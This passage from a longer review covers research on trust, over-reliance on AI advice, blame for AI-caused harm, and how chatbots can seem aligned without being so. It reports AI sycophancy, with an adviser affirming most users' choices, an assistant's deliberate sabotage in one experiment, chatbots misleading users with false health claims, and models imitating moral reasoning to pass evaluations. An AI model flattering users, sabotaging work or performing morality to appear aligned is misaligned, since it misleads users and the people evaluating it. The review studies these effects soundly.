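Bad advice from a chatbot about blood-pressure tablets does no harm until somebody acts on it. A man who receives it might find the chatbot caring and still ring the pharmacist, or he might find it cold and halve his tablets anyway because it's late and the pharmacy is shut. Since people's opinion of a chatbot may not match what they do with its advice, measuring their opinion is a poor way to learn what they will do.

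### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, distinguished trust from reliance for autopilots and factory controls. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever the person says about the system. Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't determine it. A person may trust a system but have no time to use it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves.

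Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is at the task. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See give examples of both. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

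Calibration also depends on how well people distinguish between more and less reliable answers. Lee and See say that trust has poor resolution when it hardly varies even though the system's reliability varies a great deal. A chatbot may explain well what blood-pressure tablets do and be hopeless at guessing the dose of a drug it hasn't identified, yet its caring manner would be the same in both replies. People who base their trust only on that manner can't tell which reply is more reliable, even if their trust is about right on average.

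### How to measure over-reliance

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, sees an AI's answer, and then keeps or changes their own. The informative cases are those where only one of the two initial answers was right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts these cases into four outcomes.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
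| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |

Researchers then calculate two proportions, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

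The first is the share of good advice that people accept when they were wrong, and the second is the share of bad advice that they reject when they were right. An ideal user scores 100% on both. Someone who accepts all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. More generally, if a user can't tell good advice from bad and so accepts both equally often, their two scores add up to 100%.

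Simpler measures include the "switch fraction", which is how often people adopt the AI's answer after disagreeing with it, and "weight of advice", which is how far they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these measures show how much people rely on an AI but not whether they should.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and finds that researchers don't agree on what counts as over-reliance. Some count every final answer that matches wrong advice, even if the participant had given the same answer before seeing the advice. Others count only the cases where the participant switched from a right answer to the wrong one advised. The narrower count is better for judging an AI's influence, because the broader one includes mistakes that people would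 have made without the AI.

Most of these experiments also asked people about their trust or confidence, but Raees and Papangelis conclude that such ratings don't show whether reliance is appropriate. Still, in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely more on an AI followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.43, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in behaviour unexplained. People who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to report less reliance on the AI, while people who used its explanations tended to report more.

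### A worked case: which country has more people?

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) measured both what people thought of an LLM and what they did with its advice. The researchers asked 410 US adults 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change theirs. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

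Participants got 62.7% of the questions right at first, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. The advice contradicted them on 38.6% of questions, and they followed it on 58.3% of those. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, not a significant improvement.

Each question had only two possible answers, so these averages are enough to roughly estimate the four outcomes. There were about 39 disagreements per 100 questions.

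| Who was right | Disagreements per 100 questions | Participant switched | Participant stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advice | 19.2 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| The participant | 19.4 | 11.1 | 8.3 |

Participants accepted right advice about 60% of the time (relative AI reliance) and wrong advice about 57% of the time (relative self-reliance of about 43%), so they could barely tell good advice from bad.

Switching answers didn't make participants less accurate on average, so this isn't clearly over-reliance. When two equally accurate judges disagree on a question with two answers, each is right about half the time. The real ChatGPT would presumably have done much better on such questions, so anyone who thought it was answering and still rejected 42% of its corrections may have trusted it too little. But participants were poor at matching their trust to the accuracy of the advice. Those with more accurate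 advice were no more willing to take it, and acceptance didn't fall between the first 20 questions and the last 20. Participants don't seem to have been told which answers were right, however, so they had little chance to learn.

Before or after this task, participants rated from 1 to 100 how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20 mental states. Ratings averaged 59 for the ten states related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and 12 for the ten related to experience, such as happiness and guilt. The average rating for consciousness was 22, and 43% of participants said ChatGPT had none.

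People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took clearly more of its advice. Those who attributed more subjective experience to it took slightly less, perhaps because an emotional machine seems volatile or biased. Belief that ChatGPT is conscious correlated weakly and negatively with taking its advice (−0.10). The Bayesian analysis was inconclusive about whether there was any link, but it gave strong evidence against a positive one.

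People who thought ChatGPT more conscious did say they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. For trust on the country questions, the correlation was only 0.11, and the Bayesian analysis didn't support it. Both kinds of trust correlated with how much advice people accepted, at 0.58 for trust on the country questions and 0.41 for general trust. Stated trust is therefore some guide to what people will do, but those who see consciousness in an AI don't seem to accept more of its advice, even though they say they trust it more.

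A company that made its chatbot seem more conscious might therefore raise its trust scores without getting users to follow more of its factual advice. These are only correlations, though, and having feelings wouldn't help a chatbot compare populations. Colombatto and colleagues think that attributed emotion may matter more when people ask about relationships or mental health. Those are also the conversations in which a chatbot has the most opportunity to seem moral.

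### Conversation and false information

Experiments that change a chatbot's manner can test whether that manner causes people to believe it. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 people in the United States used a simulated LLM. Adding a voice to the text made the LLM seem more human and its information seem more accurate. People also rated its information as more accurate and less risky when it called itself "I" instead of "the system", but only in one of the contexts tested.

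Higher ratings are a problem only if the information doesn't deserve them, as in a newer experiment from Penn State. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes how Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a prepared set, and the assistant gave a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

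Liao and Sundar attribute this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, people's tendency to assume that machines lack intuition and can't make subjective judgements. A conversational style weakened that assumption. This may matter more for moral advice than for health facts, because doubting that a machine can judge subjective matters is a good reason not to let it settle a family quarrel.

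The experiment also tested ways to check the answer. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Before continuing, a second group had to click a button that checked the answer against evidence. A third group could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had no such tool. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of those with a choice did so.

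Part of that fall may be due to who chose to click, since people who already doubted the assistant had more reason to check it. Every answer was false, so the experiment also can't show whether checking made people better at telling true answers from false ones or just more suspicious of all of them. McVerry reports what people believed, and the experiment gave them no treatment to accept or refuse.

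### Following moral advice

Over-reliance is harder to identify in moral questions because they seldom have an agreed answer. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, avoided this problem by checking whether ChatGPT's advice was consistent. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, they asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against, which makes it an unreliable adviser whichever answer is right.

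They then showed people one of these answers with a trolley dilemma and said the answer came from either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. The advice influenced people in both the switch and the bridge versions. A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), gives the figures for the bridge version. When ChatGPT recommended pushing the stranger, 63% of people thought it was right to push, compared with 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. Naming ChatGPT as the source hardly weakened the effect.

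People also underestimated this influence. Eighty percent said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements participants imagined making without it still differed according to which advice they had read. They estimated that fewer of the other participants, 67%, would have made the same judgement without the advice.

The true effect may be smaller than these percentages suggest. Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 recruits, leaving out everyone who couldn't later say who had advised them or what the advice was. The remaining participants had paid attention to the advice, so it may have influenced them more than it would a distracted user.

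The follow-up tested whether the arguments were what persuaded participants. Some saw advice with an argument, and others saw only a recommendation. Among those whom ChatGPT advised to push the stranger, 70% of those given an argument thought pushing was right, compared with 77% of those given none. Neither the argument nor the source of the advice made a significant difference.

A bare recommendation worked just as well, even though it expressed no concern for the victim and didn't mention rights or dignity. This is some evidence against the idea that people follow AI moral advice because it sounds moral. Perhaps people facing a horrible choice are glad of any recommendation because it spares them from deciding alone. If so, removing the moral language from a chatbot's answer would do little to reduce its influence.

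An AI's moral advice may change when the model is updated. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more in favour of sacrificing one person to save several. Consistent advice would remove the contradiction that Krügel and colleagues found, but it could also push many people's judgements in the same direction, and the 80% figure suggests that most of them wouldn't notice.

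Longer acquaintance doesn't seem to protect people either. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human. They then faced a war dilemma with five options, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 20 of the 41 with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians by sacrificing more soldiers. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and just over half returned to their original answer.

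No group of cadets reconsidered the dilemma without advice, so some of the changes in their answers may have come from answering the same question three times. The groups were also small. Still, the cadets gave the robot's moral advice about as much weight as the human's, and very few of those who changed their answer kept the new one when the same adviser switched sides.

### High trust and unchanged donations

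*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent comparison of what people think of an AI adviser and what they do. Some of the 572 participants served as advisers, and the others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Before deciding, some discussed the split with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody.

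| Measure | AI adviser | Human adviser | No adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Sycophancy, as rated by participants (1 to 7) | 5.68 | 4.81 | – |
| Advisers who affirmed the participant's actions | 87% | 47% | – |
| Average donation suggested, if any | £36.70 | £35.90 | – |
| Average donation chosen | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

The trust score measures moral trust more closely than most such scores because its questions cover honesty and loyalty as well as competence. The AI scored nearly one standard deviation higher on it. But donations did not differ significantly, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference between people with AI advisers and people with human ones.

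In conversation, the AI suggested about the same amounts as the human advisers did, apparently because it adapted to what each user wanted. When the researchers asked the same model directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. Because the suggestions were so similar, even people who followed their adviser exactly would have given much the same after talking to either kind. The donations therefore don't show that people say they trust AI advisers and then make up their own minds.

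A sycophantic adviser can therefore gain a lot of trust without visibly changing behaviour. Any harm lies in decisions that a franker adviser would have changed, so an experiment can detect the harm only by including a franker adviser for comparison. Cheng and colleagues included one in their study of personal conflicts, and the people with the sycophantic model became less willing to make amends.

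Maier and colleagues also found that people who thought their adviser was more sycophantic tended to think that adviser was less manipulative, with a correlation of about −0.4 for both AI and human advisers. This suggests that people look for manipulation mainly in advisers who disagree with them, though it doesn't establish that flattery makes people less wary.

### Too little trust

Many people would rather keep machines out of moral decisions altogether. In the study by Meincke and colleagues, people who had seen only a dilemma usually preferred a human expert's advice to an AI's. People are also more reluctant to let an AI act for them than to consult one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) introduced 121 people to three AI advisers and then described six new tasks, including making an apology and screening job candidates. Participants refused all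 three advisers in 12% of choices about whom to consult, and in 38% of choices about which one could act on their behalf in the same tasks.

People sometimes refuse an AI's help for reasons other than distrust. Someone may believe that an AI would write an excellent apology and still think the apology should come from the person who did the wrong. A refusal counts as under-reliance, as defined earlier, only if it leaves the person with a worse decision, and Park and colleagues did not test whether it did.

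Park and colleagues varied whether advisers shared the participant's values and whether they recommended the decision those values favoured. When choosing an adviser, participants most often (40%) picked the one that used the participant's values to argue for the opposite decision, while 31% picked the one that shared their values and recommended the favoured decision. This is a welcome sign that people don't always want agreement, but the researchers inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire about values, so some participants may have picked the "opposite" recommendation because it was what they wanted to do.

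Liu and Moore, in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, found that people's trust in an AI's moral verdicts, and their willingness to act on them, depended on whether the verdicts fitted what they already believed. Fitting someone's beliefs doesn't make a verdict right, so one person could trust a verdict too much while another trusts the same verdict too little.

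People may also start with less trust in machines on some subjects than on others. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), participants watched a human and a robot perform equally well at spotting a faint pattern. They rated the robot as more confident, competent and trustworthy. The difference in perceived confidence also held for general knowledge, but it was not significant when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

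Giving moral advice is probably more like reading a face than spotting a pattern. If so, people are less likely to trust an AI's moral advice automatically, and an AI that seemed warm and morally perceptive might remove their doubt. This fits Liao and Sundar's finding on conversational style, but nobody has tested it for moral questions.

People can also lose trust in an AI because of what another AI did. In the first experiment by Manoli and colleagues, one assistant's deliberate sabotage lowered people's moral opinion of other assistants of the same kind, about equally for chatbots and humans. In a second experiment, the researchers named the saboteur Ezal and asked 684 people about AIs or humans in general. The human Ezal's misconduct did not significantly affect opinions of humanity, but the AI Ezal's misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs in general. The researchers suggest that people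 see AIs as more alike than humans.

They call this moral spillover. They cite a similar finding from Longoni and colleagues, whose 13 experiments concerned mistakes in government welfare programmes. In those experiments, people also generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one human's failure to other humans.

Some generalising makes sense, since many products run on the same few models. But a hospital whose chatbot had never given a dangerous answer could lose its patients' confidence over a scandal at an unrelated company. Manoli and colleagues measured moral opinions, not reliance, so it's uncertain how many patients would stop using the chatbot. They also compared bad conduct only with neutral conduct, so they didn't test whether good conduct spills over too. If it does, one admirable chatbot could win unearned trust for the rest.

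### Is moral appearance to blame?

People sometimes rely on AI moral advice more than they should. Participants in the trolley experiments followed whichever of two contradictory answers they saw, which is hard to describe any other way. The main experiments were not designed to test whether people do this *because* an AI seems moral.

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Was there a right answer? |
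|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | People's own beliefs about ChatGPT | Changes of answer | Yes |
| McVerry | Conversational style and ways to check | Belief in the information | Yes, and the chatbot always got it wrong |
| Krügel and colleagues | The advice and the name of its source | Moral judgements | No, but the advice contradicted itself |
| Tossell and colleagues | Robot or human adviser | Changes of moral judgement | No |
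| Maier and colleagues | AI, human or no adviser | Trust ratings and donations | No |

None of these studies changed how moral an AI seemed and then measured whether people followed its moral advice. The closest evidence is mixed. A conversational manner made people believe false health claims, which suggests that a moral manner could make them accept bad moral advice. But in the trolley experiments, people followed advice given without reasons as readily as advice given with them, and followed ChatGPT about as readily as a human. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that telling people that advice about personal conflicts came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its influence.

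If that pattern holds, lowering people's trust in an AI may do little to protect them. A disclaimer could make the man with the dizzy mother trust the chatbot less without making him any less likely to halve the tablets. The Penn State result suggests that a button that checks the answer would, if he pressed it, help him more.

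## What happens to human responsibility and moral standards?

Suppose the man follows the chatbot's advice to halve his mother's tablets, and she ends up in hospital. People who see the chatbot as a moral agent can blame it as well as the man and the company that sold it, and they may then blame the man or the company less. But a chatbot can't pay compensation or lose a licence, so shifting blame to it does nothing for the mother and gives nobody a reason to be more careful.

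Blame shifts in this way only if people blame an AI more when they see a mind in it, and blame someone else less as a result. There is fair evidence for the first effect. Whether studies find the second depends heavily on how researchers ask the question.

### Is blame a fixed sum?

*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) begins with a case from 2020. Only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians at Stanford Medical Center received early COVID-19 vaccine doses, although the priority list included some administrators and remote workers. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms", and protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks".

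Joo ran three studies using scenarios based on real incidents like this one. In the first, participants rated how much of a mind each AI had and divided responsibility for the harm. In the other two, some participants read a description that made the AI seem more human. For example, the vaccine AI was described as a tall 30-year-old called Tay who liked hiking and had a dog.

| Study | How people assigned blame | Effect of more perceived mind on the AI's blame | Effect on the company's blame |
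|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (180 people) | Shares adding up to 100% | +3.8 points per point of perceived mind | −3.0 points per point of perceived mind |
| 2 (163 people) | Separate ratings from 1 to 7 | From 2.36 to 3.03 | From 5.63 to 6.04 (not significant) |
| 3 (101 people) | Shares adding up to 100% | From 5.8% to 10.2% | From 29.5% to 23.2% |

The company's blame fell only when the shares of blame had to add up to 100%. Under that rule, any extra blame for the AI must be taken from another party, so the results can show only whose share shrinks. In both studies it was the company's, not the programmer's, perhaps because a company's part in a failure is vaguer. When people could rate each party freely, the programmer, company and government all got slightly more blame along with the AI, though none of these increases was significant.

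The third study's evidence is also weaker than it looks. Joo used one-tailed tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction, and the fall for the company was only just significant (p = 0.045). Neither that fall nor the rise for the AI would be significant in the more usual two-tailed test.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) also used separate scales from 0 to 100. About 160 people each read one version of a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts.

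| What the AI decided for itself | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the user told it to hack the accounts | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| The method, after the user asked it to make money | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| The goal and the method | 73.2 | 49.4 |

Blame seems to move from the user to the AI between the first two rows, but the user's conduct also changes, since ordering a theft is much worse than asking for money. The last two rows are more informative. The AI becomes far more independent, choosing to seek power and then deciding that it needs money, yet neither party's blame changes noticeably.

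Even when people rate each party on a separate scale, blaming one may still somewhat reduce how much they blame another. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to the story, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but did not see the AI as less of one. *The Double Standard of Ownership* points out that rating two parties together may prompt people to compare them, and that people might blame each one more if they judged it alone.

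So the total blame isn't fixed when people can assign as much as they like. Compensation is different, because a court that divides liability for an injury has to make the shares add up to the whole.

### When the law leaves the AI out

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in cases where an AI had contributed to harm. Each juror divided the fault in two cases among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three.

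About 36% of jurors had given the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of them initially divided the fault identically in a case about a leaked manuscript, but redistributed the AI's 15% very differently. The last column assumes a loss of $100,000 and a state that simply deducts the victim's share.

| Division of fault | Victim | Company | User | AI | Victim's compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
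| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% | – |
| Juror A without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – | $90,000 |
| Juror B without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – | $88,000 |
| Juror C without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – | $75,000 |

Juror A moved all of the AI's fault to the company, much as the law makes an employer answer for an employee. Juror B kept the human parties' shares in proportion. Juror C gave the company less fault than before and the victim more than twice as much.

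Nguyen and colleagues use "blame leakage" for cases where the AI's share of fault shifts to the victim or user. How often this happened depends on how much of that share one thinks the company should take. Among cases where a juror had blamed the AI, blame leaked in 73% if the company should take all of it, and in 27% if the remaining parties should only keep the same proportions relative to each other. Some of the changes in how jurors divided the fault may also be ordinary inconsistency, since no comparison group divided it twice with the AI still included.

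The fault jurors assigned to the AI correlated only weakly with the mental agency (0.12) and experience (0.11) they perceived in AI systems, and neither correlation was significant. However, jurors rated the minds of the AI systems they used in daily life, not the ones in the cases, so this is weak evidence against Joo's result.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that regulations should not describe AI agents as deciding or understanding, because such language directs accountability to a subject that doesn't exist. It recommends strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if no one proves it was careless. This would protect victims regardless of what jurors thought about the AI's mind.

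### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also move in the opposite direction, from a machine to the nearest human. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title term for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, though in this case the human protects the technology's reputation.

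One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft. One pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports nevertheless focused on the pilots.

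After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, blame quickly focused on the human safety driver. Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever that software was driving. Yet soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges.

Elish accepts that operators make real mistakes but objects to treating them as the whole explanation. Not every failure produces a crumple zone. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame went to the manufacturer, partly because investigators had months to trace the fault before the story became public. Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is.

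Chatbots put people in similar positions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who has to check a medical chatbot's recommendations. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs and the nurse misses it, the nurse gets the blame.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect like a crumple zone in office work. In four studies, 1,801 people read about a mistake by a two-member team at a bank, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and used a slider to divide responsibility between the members. In every study, they gave a human at least 7 more points out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. They did this even when they imagined being that human. In the last study, they gave themselves 55.6 points alongside an AI and 45.3 alongside a human colleague.

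The researchers say that pairing people with an AI increases their responsibility. But the slider they used divided responsibility between the human and the AI, so raising the human's share automatically lowered the AI's. The results could equally mean that people blame an AI teammate less than a human one and blame the human no more than usual. The slider also left out the bank and the company that supplied the AI.

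Perceived autonomy partly explained the effect, accounting for about 5 of the 12 points in the second study. Perceived mind explained none of it, although the mind questions included whether the teammate could tell right from wrong. This seems to contradict Joo, but the measures favoured autonomy because participants rated it the same way as responsibility, on a slider between the two teammates. They rated only one teammate's mind, on an ordinary scale.

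An AI that seems independent may draw blame away from the company, but making it look like a mere tool doesn't fully solve scapegoating. If people think an AI can only follow instructions, they may blame someone who could have overruled it, and the nurse using it is easier to find than the engineer who built it.

People may also agree less about whom to blame when there are more possible culprits. In the survey reported in *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma*, 49% of answers blamed the surgeon when the surgeon made the decisions. When the robot made most or all of them, 40% blamed the surgeon, 25% the manufacturer and 21% the hospital. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* warns that if everyone is blamed a little, the total blame may be less than the harm deserves.

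### Approval when the designers come into view

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether people judge a robot's action differently when they are reminded that engineers programmed it. They gave 1,002 US adults a single dilemma. Four miners are on a runaway train that will crash into a wall and kill them. Diverting it onto a side rail would save them but kill another miner.

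Each participant judged one of four agents, saying whether it was permissible for the agent to divert the train and whether the agent should. Participants who judged the engineers were asked about programming the robot to divert it.

| Agent | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot described as programmed by the company's engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
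| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The programmed robot got significantly less approval than the plain robot on both questions. The engineers got significantly less approval than the plain robot on whether they should do it, but the difference on permissibility narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). The contrast with the repairman is less clear, since neither the programmed robot nor the engineers differed significantly from him on what they should do.

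Chen and Xie distinguish three sets of norms that value alignment could aim at:

- T1: how a human should act in the situation
- T2: how an AI should act in the same situation
- T3: how a designer should program an AI to act in it

In this dilemma, judgements under T1 and T2 were about the same. Judgements under T3 were more deontological, in that more people held to a rule against killing an innocent person even when breaking it would save more lives. A developer who wants an AI to follow public opinion would have to decide which of these opinions counts, and survey results can't determine that.

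The programmed robot is the most awkward case for anyone using approval as a target. The engineers' figures are lower partly because participants were asked a different question about them, but participants judged the two robots on the same act with the same consequences. All robots have designers, so mentioning the engineers added very little information, yet it reduced approval by about 9 points on permissibility and 10 on what the robot should do.

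A company might test its robot without mentioning the engineers and find that 79% of people think it should divert the train. After a real death, news reports would name the company, and support might be closer to 68% or 65%. Most people would still approve, but on a more divisive question, a 10-point drop could turn a majority into a minority.

People may have good reasons to change their answers. Chen and Xie suggest that programming a robot to sacrifice someone turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. People might also object to giving a machine such a decision at all. When an LLM roughly classified participants' explanations, that objection was the main or secondary theme for 7.6% of those who judged the plain robot and 12.4% of those who judged the programmed one. If these reasons are sound, approval of the plain robot is less informed than the judgment people make of the programmed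 one.

This suggests another risk of making an AI seem like a moral agent. The more it seems to act on its own conscience, the less people may think about the company that shaped its behaviour, and the more leniently they may judge what it does. Chen and Xie didn't measure perceived moral agency, so this is only a guess.

Their experiment used one artificial dilemma in one country. They also didn't tell participants whether the engineers wrote explicit rules for the robot or trained it on data. People might judge a trained system, such as an LLM, less strictly because no engineer chose each of its decisions.

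### Can a robot's question weaken a moral norm?

An AI can also affect what people consider acceptable. The robot described earlier, which asked whose phone to break, seemed more willing to break one than it was. Its question may also have made breaking a phone seem less wrong.

Williams, Jackson and Lockshin tested this possibility with 47 people in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues* (2018). Participants imagined a robot in front of two computers that were important laboratory equipment. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). Then they imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the right.

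After the robot's question, the average rating rose from 2.38 to 3.83. Participants also thought the robot would find the act more permissible (from 3.13 to 4.62) and would be more likely to obey (from 4.15 to 5.17). The study had no control group, so answering the same questions twice might have caused some of the change.

Jackson and Williams, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, added a control group and replaced the written exchange with videos of a real robot. All 58 participants first watched Pepper, a humanoid robot, chat with a researcher in a laboratory. Half then saw the researcher tell Pepper to knock over the computer, and Pepper ask which one. The other half, the control group, saw the same exchange about inspecting the computer.

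Both groups rated how permissible it was to knock over a computer, before and after the second video. Ratings rose by about one standard deviation more in the group that heard the order to knock one over, both for what participants themselves thought permissible and for what they thought Pepper would consider permissible. With only 29 people in each group, the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6 standard deviations.

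Jackson and Williams acknowledge that the researcher's order might have caused the change, since the two groups heard different orders as well as different replies. Adding a group that saw Pepper refuse the same order would help separate the effect of the order from that of the reply. Participants might also have concluded that the computers were broken or unimportant, in which case their beliefs about the computers changed, but not their views on damaging other people's property. And they rated what was permissible *for the robot*, which may not be what they would allow themselves.

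The researchers argue that robots can influence norms because people see them as moral agents. Neither experiment tested this explanation, because neither measured how strongly each participant saw the robot as a moral agent. If the explanation is right, a machine that seems more like a moral agent would do more damage when it appears to accept something wrong. It could also do more good by objecting. Jackson and Williams suggest replies such as "Do you really want me to knock over a computer?"

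An LLM's questions can also imply that something wrong is acceptable. If a chatbot asked the man whether he wanted to halve the morning or the evening tablet, the question would imply that halving either was fine.

Research on LLMs has studied the effects of approval more closely than those of clarifying questions. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model were less likely to apologise when they wrote to the other person. This result is closer to a change in conduct than anything the robot experiments measured.

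## How can a system seem aligned without being aligned?

A system can look worse than it is, like the robot that asked whose phone to break. It is more dangerous for a system to look better than it is, because people then have little reason to check it. The table illustrates each combination with four chatbots that many people ask about halving a relative's tablets.

| | Is aligned | Isn't aligned |
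|---|---|---|
| Seems aligned | Sympathises, asks which drug it is, and sends people to a pharmacist | Speaks of safety and dignity, then guesses the dose |
| Doesn't seem aligned | Replies coldly in two sentences, but never guesses a dose and always sends people to a pharmacist | Says that half is fine and nothing more |

Each example describes a habit, because value alignment includes what a system is disposed to do. A user can tell whether a chatbot is warm from a single reply, but it may take hundreds to tell whether it is safe. A developer who selects for approval may well keep the warm chatbot that guesses.

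### Moral performance and moral competence

A chatbot that gives good answers throughout a test might not give them for good reasons. Moral performance is producing morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence is the capacity to produce them because of the morally relevant considerations. Suppose a chatbot tells everyone who asks about medication to ring the pharmacist, simply because its training rewarded that sentence. This works for routine questions but fails when someone's mother has swallowed a whole packet of pills and needs an ambulance, a difference that a morally competent chatbot would notice.

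"A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models", a 2026 *Nature* article by Julia Haas and colleagues, centers on this distinction. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, describes the article with help from co-author Joshua May, a philosopher. Haas and colleagues expect competence to be the best evidence that a model will keep performing well at scale, and describe three problems in testing for it.

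The first explanation is the facsimile problem. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarises it as the possibility that a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. LLMs have probably read most published moral tests and the commentary on them, so a wise answer may come from memory. Haas and colleagues recommend writing new questions that a model will get wrong if it merely guesses what the questioner wants to hear, and asking the same question in different formats. Some models have given opposite answers when asked for a short reply instead of a choice from a list.

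Moral multidimensionality means that whether an act is wrong depends on many features of the situation. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it's usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week makes no difference. A good test would change such details one at a time and check that the model's answer changes only when it should.

Moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, so a single answer key would be wrong for many users. Haas and colleagues don't think a clever test can solve this problem of pluralism, and suggest an international effort to write tests for particular cultures.

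Someone rating a single answer can't detect any of these problems. A good imitation reads like the real thing, and a rater needs at least two versions of a question to see whether the answer changes when it should. The rating may also depend on whether the rater shares the culture that the answer assumes. May doubts that current AI systems are morally competent but thinks future ones might be.

### Finding the facts that matter

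Most evaluations identify the relevant facts for the model. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, only one required the model to find the moral issue in a raw stream of information. Only three tested whether a model can recognize when it needs more information before judging. The chatbot that never asked about the drug failed to do this.

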